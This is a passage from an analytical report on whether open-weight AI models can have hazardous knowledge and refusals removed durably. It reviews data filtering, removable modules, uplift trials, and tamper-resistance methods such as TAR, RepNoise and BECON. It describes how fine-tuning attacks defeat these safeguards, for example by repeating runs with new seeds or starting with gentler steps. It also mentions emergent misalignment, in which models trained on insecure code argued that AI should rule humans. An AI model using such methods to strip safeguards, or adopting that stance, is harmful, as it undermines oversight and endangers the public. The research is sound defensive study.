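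The separation is looser than in Shilov's version. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, half the batches from the four fields also updated the main network, because sharing some of what the model learns improves the result. In the experiment on children's stories, letting more batches update the main network raised general performance but made deleted topics easier to restore, so a developer who wants the deletion to last would have to accept a somewhat weaker model.

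At 800 million parameters, deleting modules gave almost the same results as training separate models on filtered data. The team scored each model's ability in a subject by how far through training the unfiltered model had been when it reached the same level. With full labels, both methods kept general ability close to that of the finished unfiltered model. In a 400-million-parameter experiment with half the labels removed, the filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as the unfiltered model had been 85% of the way through training. With modules, the figure was 60%, which is a useful improvement but still leaves considerable ability. Roland and colleagues think that in small models most of this remaining ability is a general command of language, which no filter should remove.

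The researchers trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects from larger models, while performance on other subjects stayed close to normal.

Roland and colleagues tested fine-tuning after deletion, but only with limited attacks. Each used about 500,000 tokens from the deleted field, repeated up to 200 times. Modules resisted the attacks about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method. Larger models appeared more resistant, but some of that gain probably arose because the attack sample stayed the same size while the training sets grew. The sample equalled roughly 22% of the original text on a field for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they modelled a limited adversary and that a larger attack should recover part of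 the capability. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 600 times as many tokens.

Removable modules also make a domain-specific rule less burdensome for legitimate users. Maiwald and colleagues note that such methods can produce two models from one training run, one to publish and a complete one for trusted users. A virologist could use the complete model on the developer's servers, but that wouldn't help a laboratory that has to run the model itself.

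### Biology and its harmless neighbours

Biology is the best candidate for removal, since much of the hazard lies in specific protocols and results. But ordinary virology is very close to this hazardous material. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) recorded a model's internal activity on hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions, and plotted both in two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary ones. The plot leaves out thousands of dimensions, and the overlap might be smaller if they were included.

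They also measured how much careless suppression reduces a model's performance on ordinary virology questions. Before any intervention, the model answered 34.3% of these questions correctly when it had to write its own answers. RMU reduced this to 24.7%, and another unlearning method to 5.4%. Refusal training reduced it to 21.7%, because the model declined almost half of the questions. Filtering may well do less damage, as Chen and colleagues' results on harmless biology suggest, but those results don't measure virology separately.

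Lee, Han and Yun got the best balance with an approach that doesn't work for open weights. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. The model still answered 29.5% of the virology questions correctly. It also refused more selectively when it had more knowledge of the hazard, which gives a company that keeps its weights private a reason not to remove that knowledge. Someone who holds the weights could retrain the model to answer without the marker, and the researchers exclude such attackers from their study. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have to accept a less precise separation between hazardous and useful knowledge than the developer of a closed one.

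Chemistry probably falls between biology and cyber. A filter can remove a particular synthesis route, with its ingredients and conditions. But the general principles of synthesis are in standard textbooks, and a capable model might combine them to work out the missing route. Large legitimate industries also use some of the relevant chemistry. Many pesticides, for example, belong to the same family of compounds as nerve agents. A filter broad enough to stop a model from working out a route might also remove much of what an industrial chemist wants from the model.

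### Why cyber is harder

Suppose a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length. Fixing this mistake and exploiting it both require recognising it, so an explanation of the bug is useful to programmers and attackers alike. The corrected code is also useful to both, because comparing it with the old version shows where the weakness was.

Insecure code appears throughout the text that coding models learn from. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, notes that their training data contains security vulnerabilities. Developers already filter this data, but the survey describes the aim as reducing exposure to vulnerable code so that models write safer programs, which is a different goal from making a model unable to carry out attacks. Filtering could even hurt defenders if models that have seen few insecure programs are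 worse at finding flaws in other people's code.

Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't settle whether hazardous cyber knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, because it was trained on research papers about security, networking and operating systems, while the main network kept all the ordinary code except Lisp. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it became worse at writing exploits. One of the researchers' example sentences for the module is about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying things, which has little to do with breaking into a company's network. Their success with Lisp is also weak evidence, because Lisp is a rare language with its own vocabulary, and attackers mostly use the same languages as other programmers.

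Researchers could learn more by training two capable coding models from scratch, one of them on data without exploit code, attack tools and accounts of past break-ins. They could then compare how well the two models build exploits and do ordinary debugging. If the filtered model were far worse at building exploits but almost as good at debugging, a domain-specific rule for cyber would look much more practical.

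Filtering pretraining data may work less well for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.3 got better at hacking during post-training. A model can practise programming by running its code and seeing whether it works, and some of what it learns that way will carry over to attacks. A pretraining filter can't remove skills the model acquires later. Biology is harder to practise this way, because a model can't easily grow a virus to find out whether its protocol was right.

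How much a developer has to remove also depends on how far the model is above the threshold. Model X is only five points over in biology, so removing the most specialised papers, plus some extra margin for tampering, might be enough. A successor that would score 95 would need a wider cut, which would remove more ordinary biology. In cyber, the cut could soon extend to the debugging skills that make a coding model worth downloading. The developer would then have little choice but to keep the weights private if it followed Papadatos's advice against open-sourcing dangerous capabilities.

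## What a model can still do without the removed knowledge

A filter keeps hazardous documents out of a model's training data, but anyone who runs the published model can paste the same documents into a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models short passages on the removed subject, the models used them almost as well as an unfiltered model did. Model X might therefore score 60 on a biology test from memory and much higher with a few papers to read. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on how much the model adds for someone who already has the papers, and on how much of causing harm consists of knowing facts.

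### Questions with and without the source text

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of papers they had used in their fine-tuning attack. They wanted questions that experts could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested the models "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

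O'Brien and colleagues published the scores as a chart without exact figures. On the closed-book test, the filtered model did about as well as guessing, which would score 25% on four-option questions. On the open-book test, it scored slightly below the unfiltered model, perhaps because the best answers draw on both memory and the provided text.

Circuit breaking worked much better here. It acts on hazardous text wherever that text comes from, so filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt, and anyone who has the weights can do both. The combination probably works because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies what the filter removed.

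The open-book test was easier than real use in one way. In their summary of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search tool that always finds the right passage, with no misleading or conflicting text. A real user has to find the passage first. It's also unclear how much thinking the questions required. The instructions to Claude asked for PhD-level questions that needed solid background knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of making them trivial for anyone who had the abstract. If they were trivial, the experiment measured reading comprehension and provides little evidence about whether a filtered model could turn a stack of papers into a workable plan.

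Because the model can still use supplied text, a company that keeps its weights private could attach a library of dual-use papers for vetted customers and withhold it from everyone else. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot control what users attach.

### Could people just search for themselves?

In response to their own result, O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. The design of their experiment almost guarantees that this is true for the questions they used, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could answer with the abstract.

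Removing knowledge is a less convincing safeguard for an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop with tools and decides what to search for and read next. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a researcher gave several models tools for searching and opening papers, then asked for a report on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. An expert molecular biologist scored the best reports from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%. DeepSeek's report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. The test had only one question and one grader, and the models had presumably read plenty of biology in training, but the result suggests that literature searches are now cheap for anyone with an open model.

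Agents can also read far more than a person can. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic set 950 agents to search a large database of DNA sequences for unusual enzymes. In 21 hours they picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed down to 20. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The discovery is contested, since a researcher in Copenhagen says his unpublished work describes the same thing, and nobody has yet established what the sequences do. But the point about search depends only on speed. If agents can quickly find information that would take a person months to find, it is not very reassuring that the person could have looked it up.

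Evidence from human volunteers also counts against the reply. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

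However, these models had not been through a filter designed to make them ignorant of the subject, so the study can't separate the help that came from remembered biology from the help that came from searching, reading and reasoning. An experiment could separate them by adding a third group. Let I be the success rate of people with only the internet, F the rate with the internet and a filtered model, and U the rate with the internet and an unfiltered model of the same kind:

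> Share of the model's help that filtering removes = (U − F) / (U − I)

If the rates were 20%, 50% and 60%, filtering would have removed only a quarter of the help, even if the filtered model scored at chance on every closed-book test. If F were 25% instead of 50%, filtering would have removed seven eighths. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, and a regulator would learn more about the value of filtering from it than from another closed-book score.

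The effectiveness of filtering would depend on how easy the removed documents are to find. A filter mostly removes text the developer was able to collect, much of it from the open web or published papers, so a determined user can often collect it too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of models, lists online retrieval among the limits on what training-time safeguards can guarantee. Filtering should be more effective where the dangerous details are scattered, badly indexed or kept behind access controls.

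### Willingness is not knowledge

Misuse also depends on the model's willingness to help, which filtering does much less to reduce. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as compliance. A model can agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, but it can't state the result of an experiment it has never read about unless it can work the result out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

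The distinction would explain a puzzle in earlier research. In 2025, two teams, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. Their explanation seems to conflict with the success of filtering in biology, but O'Brien and colleagues think it applies only to propensities.

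Their evidence is the fine-tuning experiment on two small models from Maini and colleagues. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 harmful requests that the attacks had not used, judging whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded. Filtering out toxic text barely helped. A few examples of compliance in a prompt changed the filtered model's behavior, whereas hundreds of millions of tokens had not fully restored the missing facts in the biology experiment.

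Circuit breaking did protect these models. The team also trained them on answers that complied with a harmful request but got the details wrong, which was largely ineffective. So the two safeguards appear to suit different problems. However, the attack on conduct lasted only 1,218 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large models would behave the same way.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering helped a model learn to refuse medical questions. A model can recognise a filtered subject because it is unfamiliar, but it can't recognise a request for a scam letter that way, so the finding doesn't show that filtering would help a model refuse such requests.

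A domain-specific rule tolerates the loss of refusals because it assumes that a model without the hazardous knowledge can't give useful help even when it complies. If a user can supply the missing text, the filtered model has the information and no longer refuses to use it, and the rule has not protected the refusals that might have stopped it.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Much of the work in biology is physical, and a model with extensive knowledge may not make its user any better at it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models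 ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The tasks followed the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless one. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

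The AI group did better on some parts of the trial. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model chosen after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

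"No significant difference" is weak evidence here because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Those surveyed also expected a large effect; according to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

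Both groups could search the internet, so the trial also bears on the reply about search. The reply looks roughly right for beginners doing physical work with mid-2025 models, since the models added little that people couldn't get elsewhere. Zhang's results suggest it's wrong for work on a computer. An attacker would need to do both kinds of work, and help with planning doesn't make up for failed cell cultures.

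The trial is not a worst case, though. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, and they didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. These limits could make AI look less or more useful than it would be in practice, depending on whether models are better at teaching or at logistics.

### What held the novices back

One obstacle was manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. No filter affects this obstacle, and if it were the only one, removing knowledge from a model would hardly matter for beginners.

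The models also frequently proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so although the AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner, it asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that incorrect advice was a barrier as well as a lack of hands-on know-how. They also found that the 2026 models were more accurate. In their example, the older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while the newer one gets both right.

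I think this is modestly good news for filtering and bad news for anyone relying on the trial.

If wrong advice held the novices back, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge because of filtering should hold them back too. But the trial's result may already be out of date, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new trials about every six months. Some of the bad advice also came from poor analysis of DNA sequences. This analysis depends more on skill than on stored facts, so a filtered model might do it well if given ordinary software and a paper to work from.

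The work also requires judgement about which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An agent sees what the laboratory knew at some point and has to choose the next experiment, and the researchers grade its choice against what the laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. With only 20 tasks, the scores are imprecise, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's isn't always bad.

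An experienced biologist could supply that hint, find the papers that a filter removed, recognise bad advice and do the bench work. Filtering therefore offers the least protection against experts, who may be the people most able to cause a catastrophe. The GovAI article recommends piloting trials with experts now, although such trials would be much harder to design. Steph Guerra of RAND says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. A domain-specific rule should probably be judged mainly on how much it hinders people between those extremes, who have some training but lack a specialist's knowledge.

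### What a proxy benchmark leaves out

A high score on a written test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's AI group had access to o3, yet about 95% of its members failed to complete the core tasks.

A low score on WMDP-Bio can understate what a model can still do. The benchmark tests only recall, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may also require interpreting images and using tools.

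The score also depends heavily on the format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full multiple-choice benchmark but only 46% on the completion version. The two versions don't contain exactly the same questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found large drops for every model they tried. Llama would score above or below a 60% threshold depending on which version a regulator chose.

Filtering can make a proxy benchmark less reliable. A proxy works because a model that has read enough to know the harmless facts has usually read the hazardous ones too, but a filter can remove the harmless facts and leave the hazardous ones. *Deep Ignorance* drew its blocklist from the same collection of papers as the benchmark questions, so its filter was well suited to removing what the benchmark tests. The filter may have removed hazardous knowledge equally well, but the benchmark score can't confirm that.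 A developer under pressure to pass could make this problem much worse by filtering out the proxy facts and little else.

Newer benchmarks cover more of the practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, because ordinary lab work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that published figures leave out. A filtered model that did well on such tasks could help someone troubleshoot even without knowledge of the pathogen involved. No benchmark covers the whole route to an attack. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway, and says the end-to-end risk is very hard to test.

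### Testing more than recall

The domain-specific requirement limits a model's measured capability after every attack within the budget, but that limit is ambiguous unless the requirement specifies what the model may use during the test. Suppose a filtered model scores 60 from memory and 82 with relevant papers in its prompt. If the threshold is 80, the model passes a closed-book test but fails an open-book one. The requirement should use the open-book score because it is closer to what an attacker would get.

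Evaluators would also have to combine the attacks, as O'Brien and colleagues did, by fine-tuning the model first and then giving it documents. They should also test it as an agent on long tasks, where it has to find the documents, reconcile conflicting papers and revise a plan when a result comes back wrong. Most of this testing could use harmless stand-ins from the same field. Evaluators should draw the questions and tasks from material that the developer didn't use to build the filter, to guard against a filter fitted to the test.

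A study with human participants would show whether the missing knowledge makes any practical difference, by comparing groups that use the internet alone, a filtered model or an unfiltered model. It should include both trained biologists and novices. Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, but an occasional one could check whether the quicker tests predict laboratory results.

The hardest choice is which documents evaluators should let the model use. If they supply a complete set of instructions, almost any model that can read will look dangerous, because the result will reflect the instructions rather than the model. A fairer limit would be whatever the model and a user with modest training could find themselves within the attack budget. Even then, a sufficiently good general model might cross the threshold using those documents, and its developer could not fix that by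 filtering more biology out of the training data.

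## Whether all safeguards can last in a model that stays adaptable

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but a whole-model requirement for durable behavior also covers what the model will do. No known method makes that behavior last against someone who has the weights. The best-known attempt, a training method called TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in most of its developers' tests. Outside researchers then broke it by repeating some of the same attacks with different random seeds. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about ten points. Some newer methods do better against weak attacks but still fail against strong ones.

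### Blocking one task and leaving the rest

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reviewed existing ways to prevent misuse of general-purpose models, such as licences and access restrictions, and concluded that none was enough alone. It proposed "task blocking", training that makes a model hard to adapt to one harmful task. An attacker needs more computation, data and skill than usual to fine-tune such a model for that task, but the attempt doesn't destroy the model, despite the paper's title.

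The method uses meta-learning, in which a developer trains a model to respond in a certain way to later training. Its stated aim is to block the harmful task without impairing the model's original purpose. This aim is narrower than the adaptability condition, which also protects new uses the developer never thought of.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a defence of this kind. Resistance means that harmful fine-tuning fails, whether it teaches the model a new harmful task or undoes an existing safeguard. Stability means that the published model still performs well on ordinary material. Generalisation means that the defence also works against harmful data unlike the data its developer used. If the developer trained against toxic text, for example, the defence should also withstand fine-tuning on answers to harmful questions. Trainability, the optional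 condition, compares how quickly two models learn a harmless task:

> Training steps needed by the immunised model ≈ training steps needed by the original model

Generalisation and trainability are hard to achieve together because the defence has to block harmful data and allow harmless data, even when the developer has seen neither. Before publishing the model, the developer therefore has to build a defence that can tell the two apart, using only the examples they have.

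### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, for models that write text. The developer practises against fine-tuning while training the model. An inner loop simulates the attacker and an outer loop improves the defence:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text.
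2. The inner loop takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It does this for several attacks that use different data.
3. The program measures how far each attack succeeded.
4. The outer loop goes back to the weights from before the attacks and adjusts them so that similar attacks would achieve less. The same adjustment penalises any loss of performance on harmless text.
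5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, 750 times for hazardous knowledge or 100 times for refusals, and publishes the final weights.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

> λ₁ × (average of R(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks a) + λ₂ × U(θ)

R is low if an attack has failed, U is low if the model still works well on harmless text, and the two λs set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each attack depends on the starting weights may not be feasible, so the program treats the attack's total effect as a shift that doesn't depend on them.

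U combines the model's prediction errors on harmless text with a measure of how far its internal activity on that text has drifted. It doesn't measure how well the model learns new tasks, so the objective protects the model's existing abilities but doesn't reward adaptability.

The choice of R mattered a great deal. *Self-Destructing Models* had rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors shot up in the first few steps of an attack and then fell back, so the attacker only had to keep going. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for uncertainty, that is, for spreading its guesses over many possible next words. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

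### Hazardous knowledge and refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR for two purposes. The one relevant to a domain-specific rule was to keep a model from using hazardous knowledge, which they measured with the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked the protected versions in 24 to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes the unlearning method RMU for comparison. Random guessing would score 25%.

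| Field | Unprotected | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | RMU after attack (average) | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In results from 2024, RMU had almost no lasting effect, while TAR kept the average score close to random guessing in chemistry and cyber and well below the original model's score in biology.

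However, general knowledge fell by 10.6 points on average, and by 12.6 points in the biology version, about 30% of that model's margin over random guessing. Each row describes a separate model protected in one field, whereas a whole-model rule that meant durable removal everywhere would need all three protections in the same model. If the losses added up, general knowledge would fall by about 32 points, to around 36%. They might overlap, in which case the total would be closer to the 12.6 points lost in the biology version alone.

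The second purpose was to preserve refusals, as durable conduct requires. The researchers fine-tuned each model in five ways, then used adversarial prompts to seek harmful answers. The prompts worked 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 63.9% on the TAR model, according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 61.7% for TAR. On either figure, the attacked TAR model still complied with most of the harmful requests. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

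Even in its developers' own tests, TAR protected far better against the recovery of knowledge than against the loss of refusals. A regulator can't treat its success on the WMDP questions as evidence that safeguards on a model's behavior can be made to last.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the biology version of TAR with its developers' code. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the training examples. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best attempt at each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

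The published numbers were within the range of the new results, so there is no reason to think that Tamirisa and colleagues misreported anything. But the average or typical run is the wrong measure for a rule about severe harm. Someone who has the weights can start again from an untouched copy as often as they like, and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works in one run out of five (an invented rate), ten attempts give

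> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Averaging TAR's results over many attacks has the same problem, since both kinds of requirement set a limit that must hold after every attack within the budget. Many of the attacks were also similar. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model were ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. That version claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but a later version claims hundreds.

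Qi and colleagues also examined why the defence sometimes worked. The first steps of fine-tuning changed the weights enormously, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that began more gently avoided this damage and succeeded consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected the older objective because it disrupted only the start of an attack, but their replacement seems to have depended partly on a similar effect.

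The TAR model apparently still contained the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on text that the method was supposed to preserve, with no hazardous biology in it, restored most of its score on the biology questions. An earlier release didn't even need fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in a normal chat format and read the model's full answers. A later release fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues found that TAR reduced performance on a wider range of tasks than the original tests had covered. It also made the model answer some harmful requests that the original model would have refused, which is a problem if a rule covers every safeguard.

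They did not retest the version of TAR for refusals, because its reported benefit was only marginal.

RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise, had similar trouble. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced it, reports that results depended heavily on the random seed. At the same settings, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks, RepNoise's worst results at two of the three settings were almost the same as those for a model with no such defence.

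*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also concluded that attackers can easily undo defences designed to resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers had confirmed by early 2026 that safeguards added after training could withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps at most, although developers often report that theirs withstand thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues add that methods which survive longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

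Failed defences can still be useful if people describe them accurately. Qi and colleagues compare this to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes it to mean the safe is unbreakable. A tamper-resistance certificate could be just as specific. But the comparison makes AI safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers can make many copies of an open-weight model and practise on them, which a burglar usually can't do with a safe.

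### Making harmful learning slow

Some later methods try to shape the model so that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. Training resembles walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error. In a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor, a walker who takes large steps bounces between the sides, and one who takes small steps moves along the floor very slowly. The condition number, κ, is the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape, with a standard step size,

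> squared distance to the best weights after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × squared distance at the start

After 500 steps, this limit falls below 1% of its starting value if κ is 100, but is still about 95% of that value if κ is 10,000.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposed raising κ for harmful tasks while keeping other tasks easy to learn. Its analysis covered an attacker who trains a small classifier on top of a simple linear model, a much simpler setting than retraining a chatbot. The argument also has a gap, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. This guarantees a minimum training speed but doesn't rule out fast training when κ is high.

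*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* addresses this gap with a lower limit on the remaining harmful error that depends on slope as well as curvature. If the ground is steep where the attacker starts, harmful learning can progress quickly despite a high κ. The paper's method, BECON, therefore tries to place the published model where the ground is nearly level in the harmful direction. During safety training, it takes one small trial step towards harmful behaviour, measures how much that step would help an attacker, and adjusts the model so that the step helps less. It also increases an estimate of κ for harmful data. The theory still assumes a bowl-shaped landscape and an attacker who uses all the data at every step, and neither assumption is true of real language models.

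The researchers tested BECON, TAR and RepNoise by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B models on harmful examples only. The table shows the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model then judged harmful.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
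| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON was by far the best against short attacks, but after 100 passes the three methods were almost equally bad. If a rule allowed 10% of answers to be harmful, BECON would comply when tested with ten passes and fail with 20, though an attacker would need little extra compute to run the additional passes. Changing the size of the training steps takes no extra compute, and making them five times larger raised BECON's harmful score from 1% to 34%. The researchers say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

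BECON's effects on legitimate users were mixed. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by only half a point, but it lost 4.6 points on school science questions and 3.7 on a test of common sense. After fine-tuning for three harmless tasks, it did about as well as the original at judging the sentiment of film reviews and 4.4 points better at sorting news articles, but it scored 16.0% on mathematical word problems, against 18.2% for the original. BECON would therefore fail an adaptability condition with a margin of one point. Three tasks are also very few for testing a condition that covers every legitimate task.

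The method may be more useful for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider controls the training. In one test, 200 of a customer's 1,000 training examples were harmful. After fine-tuning, the model's harmful score was 23.9% with ordinary safety training and 3.7% with BECON. Unlike an attacker with open weights, a malicious customer can't choose the training settings or run 100 passes.

BECON also made suppressed biology knowledge harder to restore. After relearning from 60 samples, a model with an ordinary unlearning method answered about 63% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 36% when the researchers added BECON. The difference is large, but the attack was very small compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used more than 24,000 papers against their filtered models.

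### Locking the weights

A developer could try to prevent both harmful and harmless training instead of distinguishing between them. In 2025, Rosati and colleagues proposed "locking" open-weight models by enlarging the most extreme values in their weight matrices, which makes fine-tuning slow.

Locked weights fail the adaptability condition, and this approach may not even succeed in locking them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* cites later work by Rosati's group as showing that defences relying only on these values have fundamental limits. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents its own impossibility results, intended to steer researchers away from dead ends and towards cryptography or changes to model architecture. These results apply to controlling the speed of learning, so they don't rule out every form of tamper resistance.

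The cryptographic methods are far from practical. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a developer could publish a model that people can run but not read or alter. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters. Llama 2 7B is more than 70 times larger than that. In the arrangement they describe, only the developer could encrypt the user's inputs, so a hospital that wanted open weights to keep its records in-house would still have to send those records to the developer.

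Another option ties the model to secure hardware that runs only the approved version. Users would need specialised chips, which many small developers and universities might not be able to afford. A developer could also publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. Users' computers would then have to contact the server for every word the model generates, and attackers can already reconstruct small hidden parts of small models. It isn't known how much harder this would be for a large model.

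These arrangements may be reasonable ways to release a dangerous model to a limited group, but they don't show how to meet the whole-model requirement in a model that anyone can adapt.

### How ordinary training changes conduct

Even if nobody attacked a model, its users would still retrain it, and some of that training weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples. One set gave the model a new persona and tone, and the other consisted of ordinary questions and answers. The model largely regained its willingness to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues got the same result with circuit breaking when they fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia text.

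Not all harmless data has this effect. Other researchers had selected the 100 examples because they were especially likely to weaken safeguards. In the BECON experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 math problems left even the model with ordinary safety training at a harmful score of only 2%. Replacing 50 of the problems with harmful examples raised the score to 10.7%. A company that fine-tunes a model on a large collection of customer conversations could easily include 5% harmful material without noticing.

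Training on a narrow task can also change a model's conduct in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the resulting models gave malicious advice in ordinary conversations and argued that AI should rule over humans, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The models seem to have learned something about what sort of assistant they were meant to be, as well as how to write insecure code.
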